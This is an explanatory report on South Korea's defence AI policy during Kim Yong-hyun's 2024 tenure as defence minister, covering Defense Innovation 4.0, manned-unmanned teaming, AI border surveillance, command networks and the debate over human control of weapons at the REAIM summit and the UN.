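# South Korean defence AI policy during Kim Yong-hyun's tenure as minister

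## Kim Yong-hyun's appointment and the defence plan he took over

Kim Yong-hyun, a retired army lieutenant general, was South Korea's Minister of National Defense from 6 September to 5 December 2024. He inherited Defense Innovation 4.0, a reform plan in which President Yoon Suk Yeol's government hoped to use artificial intelligence (AI), drones and robots to make up for a shrinking supply of conscripts. In Kim's first week, his ministry co-hosted an international summit in Seoul on the military use of AI. During his three months in office, he also put unmanned weapons near the top of his agenda and agreed with the United States to set up a technology committee.

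Kim graduated from the Korea Military Academy in 1982 and served until 2017. His later posts included head of operations at the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He had known Yoon since high school. Yoon made Kim chief of the Presidential Security Service on becoming president in May 2022, and named him defence minister on 12 August 2024. Kim's predecessor, Shin Won-sik, had held the post since October 2023 and moved to the presidential office as director of national security. At Kim's confirmation hearing on 2 September, opposition lawmakers asked whether he would recommend martial law, and he dismissed the idea as out of date. Three months later he recommended it, and Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December. The National Assembly voted to lift it within hours, and Kim resigned on 5 December. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to 30 years in prison for planning and taking part in an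 insurrection. He has a separate conviction over the drones the military flew to Pyongyang in October 2024.

### Why the ministry wanted AI

South Korea conscripts its young men, so the number who turn 20 each year largely decides how big its forces can be. The Ministry of National Defense's *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, an English summary of the plan, puts that number at 257,000 in 2022, 230,000 in 2035 and 130,000 in 2040. About four-fifths of the fall comes in the last five years. An earlier Korean-language outline, the ministry's *국방혁신 4.0* (Defense Innovation 4.0), uses slightly different figures and projects a standing force of 350,000 to 365,000 in 2040 under the existing conscription rules. The previous reform had aimed for 500,000 by 2022, and Kim gave the same figure for his soldiers in 2024, so the ministry was planning for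 a force more than a quarter smaller.

More births cannot change this forecast, because the boys who will turn 20 in 2040 are already about six years old. South Korea's fertility rate rose from 0.75 children per woman in 2024 to 0.80 in 2025, but children born in 2025 will not turn 20 until 2045. The rise does not materially ease the shortage, according to *Manufacturing Capacity, Not Manpower* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Forecast International.

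North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles were the other standing reason. South Korea's plan for countering them, which officials call the three-axis system or "3K defence", has three parts. Kill Chain is a plan to strike North Korean launchers before they fire, once an attack looks imminent. Korea Air and Missile Defense would intercept any missiles that were still launched, and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would strike the North's leadership afterwards. In March 2023 the ministry added a looser concept, the "Kill Web". An official explained in The Korea Times' *S. Korea's military to introduce 'Kill Web' concept* (2023) that Kill Chain runs in a single direction, while the web would let officers in the field revise their first choice of target and would use cyber operations and electronic warfare to disrupt a launch before it happens. Striking before a launch leaves very little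 time to find the launcher and choose a weapon, so planners saw a use for faster machine analysis.

The foreword to the Ministry of National Defense's *국방과학기술혁신 기본계획*, its science and technology plan for 2023 to 2037, cites the war in Ukraine as proof that new technology is changing the nature of warfare. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun "Dispatch of Ukraine Observation Team Necessary for National Interest"*, Kim told parliament on 11 November 2024 that sending an observation team to Ukraine was necessary for the national interest and was different from sending troops. A July 2026 paper from the Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) warned that North Korea now has troops with combat experience, and that shooting down cheap drones and rockets with costly interceptor missiles is unsustainable in a long war. The paper recommended mixing missiles with lasers, electronic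 warfare, guns and interceptor drones.

The ministry also acknowledged in its 2022 outline that the reform begun in 2006 had made the forces smaller but had done much less to compensate with better equipment. It considered the reform's gradual method too slow for technology that civilian firms were developing faster than the military.

### Unmanned, autonomous, in the loop, on the loop

An unmanned system has no crew aboard, though a soldier may steer it by radio the whole way. An autonomous system performs some functions without a person directing them. It may navigate on its own, for example, while a person controls firing.

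A camera on the fence near the border with North Korea could detect a human shape in the dark and alert a guard. The detection is autonomous, but the guard decides how to respond, and the camera cannot hurt anyone. A gun on the same fence could use identical software to recognise a person, then fire without a human deciding to shoot.

Armed forces can put a person back into that gap in two ways. With a human in the loop, the gun may find and follow a target but cannot fire until a soldier approves. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while a soldier watches and can stop it. If the soldier is distracted or has only a second to react, the gun still fires in the second case but not in the first.

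The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획*, a 2022 paper on the Yoon government's six defence priorities, grades AI in three stages: systems that perceive, systems that perceive and judge, and systems that perceive, judge and decide, which it labels fully autonomous. The scale covers what a system can do but not whose approval it needs. One of the two examples under "fully autonomous" is a system to support commanders' decisions, so the label probably overstates how autonomous the projects are.

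### Sixteen tasks to 2040

According to the 2022 outline, the "4.0" in the plan's name refers to both the "fourth industrial revolution" and the fourth long-range overhaul of the armed forces since their founding. "Fourth industrial revolution" is a common label in South Korea for AI, robotics and big data. The earlier overhauls were those of the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s.

Yoon's first defence minister, Lee Jong-sup, promised a "sturdy military based on science and technology" at his confirmation hearing in May 2022, according to The Korea Times' *Defense chief nominee vows deterrence against North Korea's threats* (2022). Yang reported in *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop* that by August his officials had divided the work into 16 tasks in five areas and picked trial units in the army, navy, air force and marines. The ministry published the basic plan on 3 March 2023. That May, Yoon launched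 a presidential advisory body, the Defense Innovation Committee, and The Asia Business Daily quoted him urging the military to develop a structure for operating crewed and unmanned systems together.

The ministry's English summary numbers the tasks as follows.

| Tasks | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The three-axis defence against North Korea; a new Strategic Command |
| 4–5 | Military strategy; operational concepts built on new technology |
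| 6–8 | Crewed and unmanned forces; space, cyber and electromagnetic operations; joint all-domain command and control |
| 9–12 | Force structure; training; reserves; technical specialists |
| 13–16 | Research; procurement; the defence AI foundation; reorganisation |

The plan's emphasis had shifted from getting civilian technology into the forces faster to countering North Korean missiles. In 2022 the list of areas opened with research and procurement, and the three-axis defence was one item in the last area. The English summary lists the three-axis defence first and gives it three tasks.

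AI runs through most of the 16 tasks, but three matter most here. Task 6 is the "manned-unmanned complex combat system", in which crewed units and unmanned vehicles fight as one force. The Ministry of National Defense plans to build it in three stages, from remote control to full automation. Task 8 is a command network across all the services. Task 15, the AI foundation, covers laws, institutions, computing power and a Defense AI Center, which opened in April 2024 under Shin. Under task 2, the ministry also lists an "AI-based decision and unmanned strike system" as part of the defence against North Korea, but gives no detail on who would approve a strike.

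The plan's short term runs to 2027, its medium term to 2032 and its long term to 2040, when the number of 20-year-old men is forecast to reach 130,000. Kim's whole tenure fell within the short term. By the end of the plan, the Ministry of National Defense expects a force built around teams of crewed and unmanned systems to "resolve the problem of manpower shortage" and minimise wartime casualties.

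On the same pages, the Ministry of National Defense states that it will carry out the innovation around "humans" (the ministry's quotation marks). It then promises to improve soldiers' service conditions and foster a military culture to match, which suggests that the word refers to the treatment of soldiers, though readers familiar with debates about autonomous weapons may take it as a promise of human control. The 2022 outline comes slightly closer to the subject of human control, stating that people are ultimately the agents of war and that technology has to be in harmony with the human element. However, this principle concerns soldiers and their equipment and does not specify who must approve a shot.

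### From Shin's last report to Kim's first speech

On 8 August 2024, four days before Yoon named Kim, Shin's ministry reported to the National Assembly's defence committee. The Ministry of National Defense's *Main content of the Defense Ministry's report* (2024) covers AI in a few sentences. The ministry was building AI-based manned-unmanned teaming and a system for operations in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. It planned to adopt a Korean version of the "modular open systems approach", a set of shared technical standards that lets engineers swap one component without redesigning the rest, so that it could field and maintain the teams quickly. The new Defense AI Center would support policy and develop technology. The report placed all these plans under one of its five headings, alongside combined exercises with the United States and the correction of soldiers' "views of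 the nation".

At the hearing on 2 September, Kim told the committee, "We will transition our military to unmanned combat systems at an early stage," according to The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Minister Nominee Kim Yong-hyun*. He promised fewer troops but a stronger force through low manpower, low cost and high efficiency. In the same statement, he kept Shin's slogan on retaliation against the North.

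He repeated the argument in his inaugural speech four days later. The Ministry of National Defense's *Any provocation from North Korea will result in severe consequences* (2024) lists his three priorities as soldiers' welfare and pay, a dominant defence posture, and unmanned combat systems. Kim said these systems would raise combat power "even with fewer troops" and at less cost, and that the arms industry that grew up around them would help the economy.

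Most of Kim's reasoning predated him. The 2022 outline already included the goals of a structure that needs fewer troops, a low-cost and highly efficient defence, and a new engine of economic growth. His welfare pledges also had a precedent, since Shin's ministry had raised the bonus for junior officers on short service from 9 million to 12 million won. Kim gave more emphasis to unmanned systems, which had been part of one heading among five, by making them one of three priorities, and he wanted the transition to happen early. Neither account of his remarks contains a new deadline, budget or programme.

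Kim's vocabulary also differed from that of Shin's ministry, which spoke of AI-based teaming. The published accounts of Kim's hearing statement and inaugural speech mention unmanned systems and science and technology, but not AI. The difference may only be one of style, but the case for fewer troops depends on AI. A vehicle that needs a full-time driver at a console keeps the driver out of danger, but the army still needs as many soldiers. It can only manage with fewer if one person oversees several machines and the machines do more by themselves. Kim's promise of a smaller force was therefore in practice a promise of more autonomy, whether or not he put it that way.

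### Kim on AI in parliament and in Washington

There is little record of Kim speaking to parliament about AI. Reports on parliament's annual audit of his ministry in October 2024 show him and the lawmakers discussing other subjects. On 8 October they argued over the manners of the general who headed military counterintelligence (The Asia Business Daily's *[2024 National Audit] Kim Yong-hyun, Defense, says at audit* (2024)), and on 24 October the parties clashed over the North Korean troops in Russia (The Asia Business Daily's *[2024 National Audit] Defense Committee National Audit Hearing Dispute* (2024)). Kim made his fullest known remarks on military AI at the Seoul summit in September, where he called it a "double-edged sword".

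On 29 October, during a trip to Washington, Kim visited the US Naval Sea Systems Command to learn about its work on mixed fleets of crewed and uncrewed vessels, and discussed cooperation on AI there, according to MLex's *South Korean defense chief stresses cooperation with US in defense technology, AI* (2024). The next day he met the US Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, for the two countries' annual Security Consultative Meeting. They announced a vice-ministerial Defense Science and Technology Executive Committee, which they wanted in place before the end of the year, in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *56th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2024). They also named autonomy, AI and crewed-uncrewed teaming as priorities, calling them "particularly vital" to the goals of Defense Innovation 4.0. Austin welcomed Kim's proposal to host a defence technology conference in 2025.

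At the press briefing, Kim described the committee's purpose more loosely, saying through his interpreter that it would explore "the application of cutting-edge science and technology in the defense sector" (DefenseScoop, *U.S., South Korea move to enhance their militaries’ technology partnerships*, 2024). He said it would also look for ways for South Korea to join technology projects under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States.

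The committee is the most concrete decision on AI associated with Kim. It continued after he left office, and Forecast International described it in April 2026 as an established body with the same priorities. The ministry had already called for a regular high-level forum with the United States on defence science and technology in its 2022 paper on defence priorities, and Kim and Austin

gave that forum a name, rank and date.

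The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, traces the idea of combining crewed and unmanned forces to Moon Jae-in's government, which preceded Yoon's and also foresaw the population cliff of the 2040s. The institute argued that Defense Innovation 4.0 could therefore survive a change of government. The plan's name has since changed. In September 2025 the next government set up a task force to write its own defence reform plan, also built on AI and with the same 2040 target for restructuring the forces, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Reform Task Force Holds First Meeting*. In June 2026 its defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, called for a "smart, elite military" powered by AI, Herald Business' *War paradigm shifting fast* reported.

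## Unmanned forces, border surveillance and command systems, 2023 to 2026

The AI programmes Kim inherited were at very different stages in September 2024. On parts of the border, soldiers already used cameras with software that could tell a person from an animal. Units that mixed soldiers and robots were still small trials, and the planned command network across the services lacked capacity and usable data. Two years later, border surveillance was still the most advanced of these programmes, although the army had begun to show its robots in public.

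### Soldiers and robots in one unit

나 and 김 (2024), in *유･무인복합체계(MUM-T) 발전방향에 대한 소고* (Thoughts on the Development of Manned-Unmanned Teaming), do not count a drone on its own, however capable, as manned-unmanned teaming. In their example of teaming, a drone scouts ahead of a low-flying helicopter, which small anti-aircraft weapons can reach, and sends back the enemy's position. The crew is then more likely to survive and can strike sooner. The two researchers, from the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), use a NATO scale to describe how closely the two aircraft work. At level 1 the crew receives the drone's data indirectly, and at level 2 directly. At level 3 the crew operates the drone's cameras or other equipment, at level 4 it also flies the drone except for take-off and landing, and at level 5 it handles those too. More control means more work for the pilot, so 나 and 김 want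 AI to take over some of that work.

The Ministry of National Defense's three stages differ in how much the machine does by itself. Their English names are "Remote control center", "Automation pilot" and "Semi-automation expansion and Full automation realization". The first is probably a mistranslation. The Korean word for "center" can also mean "centred on", so the name more likely refers to a force that relies mainly on remote control than to a building. The second is also odd, because semi-automation would presumably have to be tried in stage 2 before it could be expanded in stage 3.

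*A Study on Force Development of "AI-based Integrated Manned & Unmanned Combat System"* (Baek and Bae, 2023) reproduces a four-level Korean scale from the ministry that is much clearer about people.

| Level | What the person does | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers and controls it | Runs the engine and steering on command | Border surveillance system |
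| Human participation | Plans the route and chooses what to control | Follows a programmed plan | MQ-9 Reaper drone |
| Human supervision | Assigns the mission, plans and supervises | Analyses information and acts with human approval | "Loyal wingman" drone that accompanies a fighter |
| Full autonomy | Assigns the mission and supervises if necessary | Plans and carries out a series of tasks | Future underwater mine-clearing system |

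The two lists do not match exactly, but stage 1 looks like direct control, semi-automation covers the middle two levels, and full automation is the last. A soldier would therefore first drive the machine, then plan and approve what it proposes, and finally set a goal and check on it when needed. The AI recognises, analyses, judges and acts at both of the last two levels, which differ in whether a human must approve. "Human supervision" suggests a human on the loop, but a machine that waits for approval has a human in the loop. The scale covers missions in general and has no separate entry for firing.

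Baek and Bae expected operators to stay directly involved until about 2028 and then to supervise for ten years. They expected machines to carry out missions without operators only after that, close to the plan's end date of 2040. In 2023 they judged South Korean teaming technology to be somewhere between applied research and practical use.

Funding for crewed-unmanned teaming was already rising when Kim took office. Six days later, Korea Pro's *Artificial intelligence takes center stage in South Korea's defense strategy* (2024) reported that the draft 2025 budget set aside 306.9 billion won (about $229 million) for AI-based crewed and unmanned combat systems, compared with 213.6 billion won in 2024. The 2024 figure is labelled more loosely as "AI development", so part of the 44% rise may come from a change in what the ministry counted.

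The teams also need compatible parts, which the open standards planned by Shin's ministry were meant to provide. The navy, for instance, wants unmanned surface vessels for reconnaissance, mine warfare and combat, all of which need a hull, an engine and navigation equipment. Baek and Bae point out that a common hull would save development time and let the navy quickly build more of whichever version it needed in a war. 나 and 김 add that without a standard platform, a private firm may develop good technology that the forces cannot fit to anything they own. Work on standards for the AI itself started later. In July 2025 the Defense Agency for Technology and Quality set up a group to write them for weapon systems, according to Financial News' *'AI Standardization Working Group' Launched* (2025).

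The army formed its most ambitious trial units in 2026. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) reported that an integrated uncrewed combat unit began work in January, with six elements covering drones and counter-drone operations, robots, cyber and electromagnetic activity, networks and support. In July the army added experimental squads in Gangwon Province, where soldiers work with drones, legged robots and autonomous vehicles, according to the OECD's *South Korean Army Tests AI-Enabled Manned-Unmanned Combat Squads* (2026). The army eventually wants 14 types of test unit. It tries equipment in the field and changes it as problems appear, instead of waiting for a finished product.

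On 14 October 2026 it demonstrated the results at a training ground in Yangpyeong, Gyeonggi Province, with 85 systems, some of them prototypes. First, sensors detected hostile drones at a distance, an AI decision-support system assessed the threat, and a laser and interceptor drones dealt with them. Then smoke-laying drones and unmanned vehicles went ahead of the troops to search for threats and cross a "kill zone" covered by enemy drones. Finally, unmanned reconnaissance vehicles and combat engineering vehicles got through obstacles, and crewed forces followed to take the objective.

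The army chose the ground and the order of events, so the demonstration is better evidence that the machines can work in sequence than that they would survive combat. Baek and Bae expect an opponent to jam and deceive the networks that such units depend on. The Straits Times does not report who authorised the laser to fire.

Heavier equipment will take longer. In *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*, Kim Bo-kyoung (2026) reported the manufacturers' dates a week before the demonstration. Hyundai Rotem expects to develop its next tank, with AI-based command and fire control, in the early to mid-2030s. Hanwha Aerospace expects to complete the K9A2 howitzer in 2026. It wants to deploy the successor, the K9A3, in the mid-2030s and ultimately aims to make it unmanned. Korea Aerospace Industries makes fighters, helicopters and drones but still has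 to develop the technology to connect them, and its vice president gave no date for that.

The K9A2's automatic turret and ammunition handling will cut its crew to three or fewer. The reduction comes from machinery that loads shells, not from software that chooses targets. The K9A2 will arrive about a decade before the unmanned version.

### Cameras on the border

The border programme began with a small purchase in 2021. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the state arms-buying agency, budgeted 2.8 billion won ($2.5 million) for patrol robots and an AI monitoring system, according to Daum News' *Border to get robot cameras, AI monitoring*. The robots are cameras that run along a rail at five metres per second. Dominguez and Cazalet reported in *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems* that the monitoring system analyses video and sound.

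In 2022 the army's 5th Infantry Division began moving to AI-based surveillance at its general outposts, the guarded positions just south of the Demilitarized Zone, and at guard posts. Its sector has both mountains and flat land, which makes it a good place to collect varied data. From Korea Pro's description, the system works roughly as follows:

1. A thermal camera, or a radar that can see through foliage, picks up something moving.
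2. Software classifies it as a person or an animal.
3. If it may be a person, the system alerts the guards, and a rail camera can move along the fence for a closer look.
4. A guard checks the picture and decides what to do.

The ministry's Korean scale lists border surveillance under direct control, the level at which AI only recognises objects. Korea Pro doesn't describe a weapon in the surveillance chain either.

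Military authorities hoped that a company of about 100 soldiers could do the work of a battalion of about 500. Around 100,000 troops guarded the border, so even a much smaller reduction in troops would matter. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute called surveillance a "logical starting point" because the 5th Division already had plenty of data to train software.

Whether a company can replace a battalion, as hoped, depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. Korea Pro cites a policy study that put the false alarm rate at 1%, but does not define the rate. It could mean that one alarm in every hundred is false, so guards could trust almost every alert. It could also mean that the system raises an alarm for one in every hundred harmless things it detects, such as a deer or a moving branch, which would be far less impressive.

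An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the sensors make 10,000 harmless detections and 10 real intrusions also occur. If 1% of the harmless detections raise an alarm and the system catches every intruder, the guards get 100 false alarms and 10 real ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are real. With a single intruder, only one alarm in 101 would be real.

The system would still be useful, since checking 110 alarms is much easier than checking 10,010 detections. But guards who find nothing ten times out of eleven may start to check less carefully, and a company has fewer people to send than a battalion. The 1% figure also does not measure how many intruders the system misses, how well it works in fog or snow, or how often human guards raise false alarms. Without the last figure, the claim that AI is more reliable than people alone is hard to judge.

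DAPA announced a wider system in January 2024, eight months before Kim became minister. The system combines AI image analysis with thermal and short-wave infrared cameras to work in any weather, according to Daum News' *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*. DAPA aimed to have it on the eastern front by the end of the year, and switched it on at the 22nd Division on 3 January 2025, a month after Kim resigned. The project dated from 2022. Defensemirror.com's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) described the launch as introducing AI image analysis to the military's security operations, although the 5th Division's trials were by then in about their third year.

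By September 2025 a battalion of the 5th Division was testing a model built in-house by the Army AI Center. *Army Chief of Staff Visits 5th Division Spearhead Unit*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that the army found it "significantly more effective than previous methods" but gave no numbers. The battalion's commander said soldiers could now concentrate better on their missions, a smaller benefit than replacing four-fifths of them. In June 2026 Ahn Gyu-back called for the outposts and the surveillance of coasts and rivers to move to AI-based systems, according to Herald Business.

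### Command networks and the Kill Web

The joint all-domain command and control system, task 8 of the plan, would let a commander see data from every service's sensors and give orders to any service. AI would first help track objects in this large volume of data. Baek and Bae expected it to start analysing warning signs and recommending courses of action between about 2028 and 2038, and to work as a kind of intelligence and operations officer after that.

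The Kill Web applies a similar idea to North Korean missiles. If a drone spotted a launcher but the missile unit assigned to destroy it was out of range, other units on the web would already have the same information, so an officer could switch to an aircraft or an electronic attack without returning to an earlier step. Korea Pro calls the web an AI enhancement of the Kill Chain that should give commanders a current picture at every stage. Software would have to update that picture and help match targets with available weapons.

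In late 2024 much of the groundwork was missing. Baek and Bae had described a military network that was too small for the data crewed and unmanned teams would produce, and easy to disable because of its layout in rear areas. A replacement, due in September 2024, would make the link to each division about 32 times as fast, raising it from 622 megabits to 20 gigabits per second. The data were a harder problem because the services had no common standard for data on firepower, manoeuvre or command, according to Bae (2024) in *Force Development for Defense Data in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. The first phase of the ministry's AI platform, finished in 2023, also left out the classified network that the forces would use in battle.

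According to Bae, the navy tried in 2021 and 2022 to assemble data for software that would identify ships, but it had too few photographs of North Korean vessels. It made substitutes from 3D models, but these were very inaccurate. Workers labelled the data by hand, which was slow and introduced more errors, and the project never got as far as training the AI. Software that reads chest X-rays and finds fractures did better because military hospitals had plenty of images. Border cameras can film people and animals every day, but there is no large collection of footage of North Korean attacks.

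In *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, Suon Choi, a research fellow at KIDA, expects AI to bring real gains in surveillance, target recognition and decision support, and thinks they could strengthen deterrence. But Choi warns that AI may misread data or an adversary's behaviour when tension is already high. Faster decisions could also leave less time to manage a crisis and fewer chances to communicate and de-escalate.

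Shin Seung-ki, also at KIDA, told Korea Pro that an AI system that passed military tests could reduce the errors people make when tired or inattentive. He added that better information would help commanders decide faster and more accurately.

Both can be right, because they are largely talking about different errors. A tired guard misses something that is there, and a machine that doesn't tire should help. Choi worries more that something harmless will be interpreted as a threat. As at the fence, even a fairly accurate system will produce mostly false warnings if North Korea moves launchers far more often for exercises than for an attack. A false warning could start a war under a plan to strike before the enemy fires, whereas at the fence it wastes some of a guard's time.

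If AI finds a launcher ten minutes earlier, officers can use those minutes to check the report, or they can strike sooner. Choi's concern is reasonable because the Kill Chain favours striking sooner, but neither the joint system nor the web requires it.

In 2026 most of the command programme was still being developed. The Straits Times reported that the army was developing what it calls a "digital backbone" to connect drones, robots, sensors and decision-support systems, starting with small units before moving to larger ones.

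### The institutions, before and after Kim

Kim did not found either of the two main AI bodies that existed during his tenure. Shin opened the Defense AI Center in April 2024 at the Agency for Defense Development in Daejeon, with about 110 civilian and military staff. According to The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*, its work covers teaming, battlefield awareness and military uses of civilian AI.

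The Defense Data and AI Committee also predates Kim's tenure, by three months. Bae traces it to a ministry directive of 3 June 2024, which expanded the role of a data committee that had first met in December 2022. The vice minister chairs it, and its members include senior officials from the ministry, the services and the research agencies. The committee reviews policy and helps decide which AI projects to pursue. In December 2025 it was still choosing which "core data" to prioritise and preparing rules to give the services a shared definition of defence data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Holds Defense Data and AI Committee Meeting* (2025).

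In September 2025, a ministry official told Yoo (*South Korea to move decisively in adopting AI in defense operations*, 2025) that the ministry had focused mainly on study and preparation in earlier years and would now adopt AI as broadly as possible. Administration, personnel management and surveillance would come first, and large-scale combat uses would take longer because the technology was not ready. The official worked for a new government with reasons to contrast itself with the old one, and the 5th Division's trials went beyond study. But for teaming and command, the official's description of the earlier years fits what Bae wrote in Kim's last weeks as minister.

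Ahn chaired a review of the ministry's AI work on 18 November 2025. About 30 officials discussed a plan to demonstrate teaming and ways to give companies better access to military data, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025). The ministry eventually wants an AI "policy staff" to advise the minister and an AI "combat staff" to assist commanders in the field. Ahn called AI "no longer optional" as troop numbers fell. Six weeks later the ministry announced a new assistant vice minister post to oversee AI, a responsibility previously spread across several departments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Establishes Assistant Vice Minister to Oversee AI*.

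Procurement may be a bigger obstacle than organisation. The South Korean government noted in its national AI action plan of February 2026 that AI changes every three to six months, while buying a conventional weapon takes ten years or more. It wants a much faster procurement process for military AI. Otherwise, the forces could receive software that was out of date before they had finished specifying it.

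On 12 October 2026 Ahn's successor, Kang Shin-chul, opened the first of five regional AI hubs at Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) calls it the first defence AI centre, but it is separate from the Defense AI Center that Shin had opened two and a half years earlier. The names are easy to confuse, especially since Shin's centre is in Daejeon and one of the other hubs will be there too.

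The ministry runs the Pangyo hub with Ajou University. Researchers there will train humanoid and multi-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and look for dangerous chemicals. The Daejeon hub will work on AI agents with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and the Busan hub will work on maritime logistics. The other two hubs will develop systems more closely tied to decisions about using force. The Yongsan hub, in central Seoul, will use classified data to develop command systems, and the Yangjae hub, in southern Seoul, will develop automated target recognition for the air force.

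## What Korean officials said about human control, from the Seoul summit to 2026

Critics of autonomous weapons wrote to the South Korean government in 2018 to ask how it would keep weapons under human control. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading state-funded university, had just opened a military AI laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and more than 50 AI researchers abroad announced a boycott of the university. The researchers called it off after KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked "meaningful human control". The promise covered only the university's research, not the armed forces' decisions about which weapons to buy and how soldiers use them.

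### Two ministers at the Seoul summit

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Seoul hosted the second on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. It drew 1,952 people from 96 countries, according to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

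Kim had been minister for three days when he welcomed the summit's participants. He called AI a "double-edged sword" that was greatly improving military capabilities but could cause harm if misused. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) also quotes him calling for "thorough standards and norms" and promising that his ministry would work with other countries to make sure military AI followed ethical standards. He also wanted "a balanced approach", according to his ministry's report, *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024). During the summit he watched a robot explore by itself at the Agency for Defense Development's stand.

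In Kim's metaphor, the danger comes from misuse. But soldiers can also do harm while using a system as intended, for instance if its software mistakes a farmer for an infiltrator. Debates about human control are largely about such errors. In the published accounts of his speech, Kim neither mentions them nor promises to keep a human in the loop.

Kim gave a keynote at the ministerial roundtable the next day. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) records the speech but not its content.

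The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, addressed human control more directly. He wanted participants to discuss ways to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions "without appropriate human oversight" (Cho, *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, 2024). He also listed legal reviews and safeguards against misuse as topics for discussion. He did not describe human oversight as a rule for Korean weapons, and "oversight" could equally mean a human on the loop or a human in the loop.

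The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, more directly named human control as one of the "important conditions" the summit was setting out, according to *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The references to human control at the summit therefore came from Cho, Brekelmans and the document the states endorsed. Kim may have mentioned it in his keynote, but nothing published shows that he did.

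### What the Blueprint for Action commits states to

The summit's outcome document, the REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024), is not legally binding, and most of its 20 clauses begin with verbs such as "recognize", "stress" and "encourage". Lee's Reuters report, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, described it as more practical than the document from The Hague.

Clause 9 contains the main principles. People remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. The relevant staff should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. Clause 9(e) calls for "appropriate human involvement" whenever states develop, deploy or use military AI. States should also take appropriate steps to address "human judgement and control" when force is used.

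The second half of clause 9(e) is about force, so a state could not satisfy it just by having engineers test the software. But the states did not agree on which measures are appropriate, so one army could require a soldier to approve every shot, another could let a commander approve a whole mission in advance, and both could claim to comply.

Clause 9(c) rules out blaming the machine for an attack, but it does not require anyone to decide at the moment of attack. A commander can be accountable for a drone that chose its own target, just as they can be for a minefield that nobody was watching.

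The states use stronger language for nuclear weapons in clause 5, where they call it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This covers the information that leaders receive as well as the launch. The wording goes back to a 2022 working paper by France, Britain and the United States, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so the Blueprint's firmest sentence on human control has little bearing on the weapons the country is building.

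RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, identified three points as potentially important for future norms: human control over nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance (RSIS, 2025). It did not include the general clause on human involvement.

Other clauses protect the freedom to develop military AI. Under clause 12, work on responsible use should not hamper research and innovation, and under clause 18 the approach should be "flexible, balanced, and realistic". Kim's call for balance fits these clauses well. Three days earlier he had promised more unmanned weapons and fewer troops, and nothing in the Blueprint required him to change that plan.

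### Who endorsed it, and who didn't

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint at the summit, including South Korea, the United States, Japan, France, Britain, Pakistan and Ukraine. South Korea later put the number at 63 in its statement to the *First Committee of the 79th Session of the UN General Assembly*, the committee that deals with disarmament.

China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial roundtable but declined to endorse the summit's outcome document. India and Israel attended but did not endorse it either, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

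China's decision was a step back, since it and the United States had both signed the 2023 document. The foundation gives two possible reasons. Some observers suspected that China wanted to stay free to compete with the United States in military AI. China may also have preferred talks under the UN to a process it saw as dominated by the West. At the roundtable, its delegates cited China's own Global Initiative for AI Governance, launched in October 2023.

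The absence mattered because waiting for human approval can slow an army in a fight, and a government will accept that delay more readily if its rivals do too. Neither China nor Russia, the two large military powers nearest the Korean Peninsula, had made even this non-binding commitment. That gave the endorsing states a reason to keep their own promises loose, though the wording was already loose before China declined to endorse it.

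### From Seoul to the United Nations

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, not Kim's ministry, speaks for South Korea at the UN. In autumn 2024, South Korea and the Netherlands proposed a resolution on military AI and international security, which the First Committee adopted on 6 November. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024) calls it the first UN resolution specifically about military AI. The two governments had been working on it since early that year, well before Kim took office.

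In the resolution, states affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Korean ministry's list of the resolution's key points also includes help for developing countries and a role for international organisations, academics and civil society, but omits human control. The General Assembly adopted a second resolution with the same title, 80/58, in 2025.

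States discussed autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The treaty's members had set up a Group of Governmental Experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in Geneva. The group works by consensus, so one objecting state can hold up an agreement. In late 2024, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62, which added informal consultations in New York that were open to every UN member.

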